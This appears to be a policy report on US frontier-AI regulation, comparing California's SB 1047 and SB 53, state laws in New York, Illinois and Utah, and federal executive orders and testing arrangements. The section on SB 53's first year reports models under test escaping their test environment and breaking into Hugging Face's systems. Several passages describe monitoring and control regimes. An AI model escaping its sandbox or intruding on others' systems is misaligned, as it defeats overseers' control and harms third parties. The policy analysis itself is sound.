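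When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help design new rules. Li would lead it with Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. Her role made it hard for the bill's critics to dismiss the group's conclusions as the work of safety campaigners.

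The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and called its approach "trust but verify". Companies would disclose what they knew about the risks of their models, and others would check those disclosures. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the disclosures might include the results of internal safety tests, and the state might keep a public register of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines. The recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, according to Transformer, except that the group hardly discussed legal liability.

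Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the report. An early version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in late August 2025. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The Public Press found that amendments on 5 September cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also narrowed the duty to report the theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights to cases that caused injury or death.

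SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plan but dropped most of the provisions for judging it, according to a comparison based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the text of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as sent to the governor | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
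| Safety plan | Must be good enough to meet a standard of reasonable care | The developer decides on its safeguards, publishes them and must keep to them |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Release | Barred if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed after the developer publishes a report on the model and its risks |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
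| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also requires large developers to submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum says these protections cover contractors, while the Public Press reports that a late amendment left them out. The bill also keeps SB 1047's CalCompute provision.

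SB 53 is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, when it asked for published plans whose content was up to the company, enforcement only against dishonesty, and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. But SB 53 omits what Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, a rule that a company would share liability if a flaw in its plan contributed to a catastrophe. A published plan could still help a judge decide in an ordinary lawsuit whether a developer took reasonable care.

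### Why Newsom signed one and not the other

SB 53 passed the Assembly by 57 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Opposition in the Assembly fell by more than half compared with SB 1047, but the Senate vote hardly changed. Both bills passed comfortably, so their different outcomes must be due to the governor.

Narrower coverage explains little about why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. According to the Public Press, SB 53 applies to five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), and SB 1047 was also aimed at companies of that size. Two of Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53. It selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, regardless of whether they are used in high-risk settings, and it addresses catastrophe, not discrimination or job losses. If those features had decided the 2024 veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

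SB 53's softer tools better explain why opposition eased. Wiener had tried to answer the fears about open source and start-ups in August 2024, but SB 53 left out the provisions that had made those fears plausible. Once the state no longer judged whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, Meta had much less reason to fear responsibility for other people's versions of its models, and start-ups had less reason to fear that Meta would stop publishing them. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that several of SB 1047's opponents, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced. The remaining complaints had more to do with what the bill actually said. Transformer found that companies objected, mostly in private, to paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of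 state laws.

Expert support probably helped persuade Newsom to sign, since rejecting a bill based on his own commission's advice would have been awkward. But legislators removed the audits, even though the group had written that "Independent verification mechanisms are necessary". They also never restored liability, which the group had barely mentioned. The group's advice may have made it politically easier to pass the parts of the bill that companies could already tolerate.

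There is less evidence that industry wanted SB 53 as a single workable standard. Tran lists OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies that lobbied against it, though the Public Press says Google took no public position. Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have given companies a way around the state's requirements, so the request doesn't show that OpenAI wanted them. The final law does let California accept federal rules in place of its own, which may have made it more acceptable to companies.

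Newsom may simply have wanted a law by then. In his signing statement, he presented the bill as a way to protect Californians while pressing the federal government to set national standards. He also had conflicting political incentives. Transformer noted that a possible presidential candidate could gain from taking on large technology companies, while Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said that Newsom needed the industry's money. A mild law allowed him to regulate the companies without demanding much from them. Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the governor's office took part in discussions that led to the late amendments. Because his office helped negotiate the text, Newsom's willingness to sign cannot be treated as a separate explanation from the softening of the bill.

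### The critics' reply

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step but argues that it lacks the parts that would make companies safer. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI argues that a developer could comply by publishing a plan to do essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. A developer that published a stronger plan could replace it with a weaker one if it became inconvenient. A company that discovered a serious danger in a model already in use would have no duty to reduce it. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because nobody has the job of checking compliance.

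Defenders of SB 53 can answer that it made voluntary promises enforceable and required companies to disclose information that regulators would need for anything stronger. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation, the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored the bill, described it to the Public Press as "evidence-generating policy". SB 53 kept a weaker version of the duty to have a safety plan from SB 1047, which had been vetoed. It did not keep the duties to make the plan good enough and to hold back a model that remained too dangerous. Whether SB 1047's core duty survived therefore depends on which duty one regards as the core.

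### The law's first year and the return of audits

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and incidents that summer exposed a gap in its reporting rules. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts. None of these incidents triggered a duty under SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), and a break-in to a company's computers usually causes neither.

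SB 1047 might well have required a report of the hack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, even if nobody was injured, provided that this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued over whether the hack met this test, but the comparison gives some support to the view that the 2025 compromises gave up important protections.

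In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to expand it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request was narrow and closely matched an incident that had already embarrassed the company.

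Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law in November in *Trust but Verify*. They value it as a source of evidence and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But they conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must do more to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the published plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The reviewers are sympathetic, since they include Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group that devised the approach.

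Separate bills had meanwhile brought back independent checking. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, to register AI auditors, in February 2025, with Wiener as a co-author. The Assembly passed it that June, but FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence* shows that a Senate committee shelved it on 29 August, just as audits were being removed from SB 53. In September 2026, after the summer's breakouts, Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry and sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and McNerney presents it as carrying out one of the working group's main recommendations.

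OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction, although it preferred a federal requirement. The laws require far less of developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. California is preparing to set standards for auditors of frontier models, but for now it does not require any developer to hire one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects the framework to lead eventually to more required audits.

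## Similar safety bills in New York, Illinois and Utah

Other states soon modeled bills on SB 53, California's compromise on frontier models. New York enacted its own bill in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble SB 53. Illinois added annual audits to the same basic design in July 2026, while Utah's House of Representatives did not pass a similar bill. The bills are so similar that their wording can explain only part of the difference in their outcomes.

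### The duties compared

New York has two columns in the table because its legislature replaced the whole text before the law took effect. Both chambers passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in June 2025, and the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the version that will apply from January 2027. The Utah column follows the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), and the Illinois details come mainly from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

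| | New York, as passed | New York, as amended | Utah HB 286 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Models from 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, with audits above $500 million in revenue |
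| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Developer chooses its safeguards, publishes them and must keep to them | Developer chooses its safeguards, publishes them and must keep to them | Developer publishes its own plan, and an auditor checks that it keeps to it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Required |
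| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Child protection plan | Not required | Not required | Required for chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use | Not required |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

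### New York: a strict bill becomes a copy of California's

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The version that passed in June 2025 was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the developers' tests. The first printed version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had also protected employees and provided for audit reports, but the sponsors dropped both before the final votes.

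Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the bill in December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The Senate approved the agreed changes 58 to 1, according to the bill tracker PRIA, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026.

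The amendment removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. It required a "frontier AI framework" instead of the old safety protocol. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators copied the framework's contents from California's law. Cooley also says the amendment dropped an annual audit and a section protecting employees, but neither was in the bill that passed in June.

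Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. The June bill required a report when the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. New York adopted the same limit as California, where it kept the Hugging Face break-in outside the state's reporting rules a few months later.

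Some of the changes made the law tougher. They created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay towards its costs. The law also kept its 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. On the survival scale, the act is rated enacted but weakened, and its release condition is rated dead.

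New York's bill had become tied to a dispute over whether states should regulate AI at all. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Hochul signed soon after President Trump's order of 11 December, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a light national standard. Technology companies had long complained about a patchwork of state rules, and copying California's text answered much of that complaint. But a simpler explanation for the timing is that California had enacted SB 53 between the New York legislature's vote and Hochul's decision, which gave her a ready-made alternative that large developers would have to follow from January 2026 anyway.

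### The money for and against Alex Bores

Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan, and the super PAC Leading the Future ran advertising against him. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributes the advertising to anger over his AI legislation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group favours a federal framework over state laws.

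According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million for him. These groups included Public First Action, which Anthropic backs. Brad Carson, who founded the Public First network, is also president of ARI, which criticised SB 53 as too weak.

Both groups spent money on the race partly to send a message to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, founder of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that fought SB 1047, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show legislators what would happen if they regulated AI without the industry's input. Public First Action wanted to show that it would defend them.

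Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. He had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). But Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI policies. He had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters object to AI safety rules.

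Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had backfired. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened. The attacks may have backfired, but the $19 million spent in Bores's favour could also explain much of his rise. Encode AI had sponsored SB 1047, so Calvin had his own reasons to see the result as a defeat for the industry.

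AI probably did not decide most people's votes. Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other. In his concession speech, quoted in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, Bores said, "I didn’t get in this race to make a point about AI." Lasher, a supporter of the RAISE Act, talked about AI on election night in terms of subjects the act does not deal with, saying that he would not take his cues from AI companies on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

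### Utah: child protection and the White House

In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 combined California-style safety plans with separate plans for preventing chatbots from seriously harming minors. It would also have gone further than California on incident reporting by requiring developers to disclose a loss of control that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt.

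Fiefia presented the bill chiefly as a way to protect children. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that his inspiration was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. On the House floor, Fiefia argued that the chatbot's developer had rushed it out without following its own safety protocols. Raine's case connected the two halves of the bill, because a law requiring companies to follow their published plans would apply to such a failure.

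The Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that regulation should be left to the states, and a House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January 2026. But on 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration’s AI Agenda". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks not to proceed and had offered no changes that would satisfy them.

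The memo described HB 286 as a challenge to the president's policy on who should regulate AI, without mentioning any of the bill's provisions. The Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain how the bill would threaten national security. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that this was the motive, because David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had pushed to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

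Federal authority has some bearing on state AI laws, because five or six companies serve the whole country. Someone who thinks that only Congress should set those companies' duties has a reason to oppose any state bill, however well drafted. HB 286 addressed the question only in a clause that would have let companies follow equivalent federal reporting rules. Trump's December order had also exempted child safety from its plan to override state laws. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a promise to conservatives, saying it had justified the order as a defence against "woke" regulation in Democratic states and then targeted Utah.

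The White House memo opposing Utah's bill probably helped to kill it, but the House had already put the bill on hold. The legislative history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the House "circled" the bill, as this is called, on 5 February, a week before the memo. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead places the memo a few days before the House majority leader moved to circle the bill. The White House may already have been applying private pressure by 5 February, but the memo itself can explain only why the bill never came back to the floor.

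On 3 March the House returned the bill to the Rules Committee, and three days later it went into the file of bills that had not passed. It never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the Senate. Melissa McKay, whose group had campaigned for the bill, blamed the memo for creating confusion and conflicting opinions mid-session. House Speaker Mike Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying the bill and that he understood the administration's concerns.

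Another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, offers a partial test of whether child protection would have done better alone. It dealt with child safety and chatbots, without the rules on catastrophic risk. The House passed it by 68 to 1 on 20 February, eight days after the memo about HB 286, which showed that House Republicans were willing to regulate chatbots to protect children. But the Senate rejected it by 12 to 15 on 5 March, as PRIA records, even though its sponsors included the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, to whom the White House had addressed its objection to HB 286.

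### Illinois: a harder rule with almost no opposition

Illinois passed the strictest of the new laws by the widest margin. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state House approved SB 315 unanimously in late May 2026, and that Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, announced the same day that he would sign it. The Senate had already passed it 52 to 5, according to the website anintent, which cites NBC News. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

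Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. This restores, in a limited form, a duty that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. The audit addresses ARI's complaint that nobody checks compliance with SB 53, but not its complaint that a company can promise very little.

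The dispute over federal power arose in Illinois too, but there it gave politicians a reason to support the bill. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Supporters presented SB 315 as part of a national standard built by the states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

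Several other things made SB 315 easy to support. Apart from the audit, it added few requirements to those large developers would already face in California or New York. They would have until 2028 to prepare for the audit, and companies with revenue above $500 million could easily afford one. The Illinois legislature also tended to pass AI rules by large majorities, as it had with its two laws on video interviews. Public alarm over the Hugging Face break-in did not affect the vote, which took place before the break-in.

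### Party control, federal pressure and timing

The obvious difference between Utah and the other two states is which party is in control. The parties do not seem to disagree over the rules themselves, because Republicans joined the unanimous votes in both the Utah committee and the Illinois House. Party control matters more because it determines whose disapproval a chamber's leaders have to fear. A Republican speaker has much to lose by defying a Republican president, whereas a White House memo against SB 315 might have made Pritzker more eager to sign it.

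The Florida case supports this explanation. The state Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but House Speaker Daniel Perez said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws and would not bring the bill to a vote, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). In both Florida and Utah, Republican leaders stopped a Republican bill without making their members vote against it. Many of those members resented the pressure, and fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that officials were pushing states to abandon bills that would protect children and reduce risks from leading AI companies.

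Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for his part in the dispute. He criticised AI companies' political spending during his campaign for the state Senate, and in June 2026 he defeated the incumbent, Dan McCay, with 69.5% of the primary vote. The result suggests that House leaders had less to fear from their own voters than from the White House, but one local primary cannot show how Republicans elsewhere feel about AI regulation, and voters may have preferred Fiefia for other reasons.

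Timing also favoured Illinois. Utah's House received the memo halfway through a short session and had about three weeks left to act. Illinois legislators voted almost three months after HB 286 died and could copy laws already passed in two large states. The campaign against Bores was under way when they voted, but it evidently did not deter them. Party control, federal pressure and timing all favoured Illinois over Utah, and three states are too few to measure how much each contributed.

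Both of the weaker laws may become stricter. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill to have outside verifiers check compliance with New York's law, and California has begun setting standards for auditors. Fiefia said in December that he would reintroduce his bill in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Congress could block these efforts by passing the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from requiring audits and incident reports from frontier developers.

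## Biden's AI order and the charge of "woke AI"

The federal government adopted a reporting rule for frontier models almost two years before California did. President Joe Biden included it in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order also dealt with jobs, privacy, racial equity and civil rights, and Republicans campaigned against all of it as a left-wing project. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

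### The reporting rule and the sections around it

Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

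Companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model's weights and explain how they protected both from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

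The rule was compulsory because it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. But it required only disclosure to the government, so a company could still release a model that did badly in a test. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required far more. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the federal rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Trump took office.

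Most of the order was about other things. It listed eight principles, one of which required AI policy to be consistent with the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Another was that workers needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Section 6 directed the Labor Department to write good-practice principles for employers on job losses, pay and staff monitoring. Section 7 called for a report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing, and guidance on discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits.

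Much of this consisted of studies and advice on existing law, but the equity sections that Republicans objected to also affected policy. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies used AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes.

The reporting rule could have operated without any of those sections. The two parts overlapped in one place, the order's definition of red-teaming, which gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as examples of flaws testers might find. Companies were to report tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and that guidance could have included tests for discrimination. Until the guidance existed, the order listed the tests to be reported, which covered biological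 weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

The Biden administration itself encouraged people to see safety and fairness as one subject. Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London at a summit on catastrophic risks. Fortune (2024) reports that she turned to present-day harms, asking whether an elderly man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him". Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, praised her for widening the conversation. Combining the two subjects probably appealed to civil rights groups and unions, but it also made the reporting rule harder to defend as a separate security measure.

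### How the whole order became "left-wing"

Trump indicated soon after the signing that he would cancel the order. Republicans made this a formal pledge in their July 2024 platform, writing that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The platform did not mention the reporting rule or specify which ideas it meant, and the Trump campaign did not answer Fortune's request for details. The pledge combined an economic complaint with an ideological one, and Grant points out in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that it appeared in the platform's chapter on the economy, under a heading about innovation.

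Not all Republican activists wanted less oversight. At the party's convention that month, Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024) found delegates who wanted Trump's AI policy to take account of privacy, misinformation and workers, all of which Biden's order had addressed.

Some of Trump's new supporters in the technology industry objected specifically to the reporting rule. The investor Marc Andreessen criticised its use of computing power to decide which models deserved scrutiny, and warned of "onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. On a podcast, his business partner Ben Horowitz read out the platform's pledge, called it "a good plan", and said they had discussed their proposals with Trump at a dinner. As Fortune reported it, their case against the rule concerned competition and cost, not diversity.

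Trump revoked Biden's AI order through one titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement AI order. The White House's fact sheet on the replacement, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), repeatedly criticizes burdens on companies and "unnecessary government control". Only one line deals with ideology, and it repeats the order's statement that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025).

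The replacement order mentioned neither the reporting rule nor the equity sections. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI. Agencies could therefore keep work that passed the review. The order also called for revising, rather than rescinding, two memoranda on how the government buys and uses AI.

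### "Woke AI" as a purchasing rule

In July 2025 the charge of bias became federal policy in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order uses the word "woke" only in its title. Its text refers instead to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it calls "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies it objects to. Its definition of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different races or sexes appear in a model's output, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

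The order gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did for other races. A third model's response was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Inaccurate pictures of historical figures are a defect whatever one thinks of diversity policy.

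Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must be neutral tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". The second principle is hard to apply neutrally, since its only example of dogma is one side's ideas. The requirement may be fairly mild in practice, because a supplier can satisfy it by disclosing any ideological judgments built into a model, for instance by showing the agency the model's standing instructions. A supplier that breaks the terms and does not correct the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

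The equity sections of Biden's order mainly concerned decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or bail, while Trump's purchasing order concerned what a chatbot says and draws. Trump's order also said the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and it contained nothing about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Someone could consistently support both the purchasing order and Biden's reporting rule. The dispute moved to the states in December 2025, when another Trump order, this one against state AI laws, claimed that Colorado's discrimination law pushed models towards false answers.

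### Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026 Trump applied the word "woke" to limits on how customers may use a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human control. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to do either, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate within the law.

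On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

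The two sides disagreed about whether the seller or the buyer decides how a weapon or a surveillance tool is used, and they would have disagreed however the dispute was described. Neither restriction had anything to do with race, sex or the accuracy of a model's answers. By calling the company "woke", Trump tied it to the quarrel over diversity, in which his supporters had already chosen a side. There is little reason to think the label caused the breakdown, since the two sides had already failed to agree on the contract when Trump used it.

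### The testing institute gets a new name

Federal testing continued after the reporting rule ended. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test models by agreement with their developers. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

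The centre's work changed less than that language suggested. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists the centre's priorities as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and foreign influence through rival countries' AI. Biden's order had also put biological weapons and software vulnerabilities at the top of its list of tests. The centre stayed inside NIST, according to NIST (2025), and became the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested. However, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February 2025, and by May 2026 Chris Fall was in charge of the centre.

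Observers disagreed about how much the new name mattered. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The record of tests supports MacKenzie more than Carvao, but Carvao's point about accountability has held up better because the government has since made more of its testing secret.

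The company agreements survived too. The Congressional Research Service says NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says officials had renegotiated existing partnerships to fit the new administration's instructions. By then the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers could see what the models could do.

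In one respect, the government learned more in 2026 than it would have under Biden's rule, because it could test models directly rather than see only the companies' own results. But the companies could now refuse, and the government had lost its right to reports on training runs, the security of model weights and large computing clusters.

### Testing in 2026: voluntary and mostly secret

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Nothing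 in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service notes that some of these tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. But officials contrasted Biden's "top-down" approach with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

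The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary testing framework was final, but had not disclosed the document, the measures or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, which leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess models independently.

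Testing was not always as voluntary as the order implied. Although the administration rejected licensing in principle, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

After the summer's AI break-ins, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

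Biden's rule and its two successors differ mainly in what the government can demand.

| | Biden's reporting rule, 2023 | Trump's testing order, 2026 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes | No | No |
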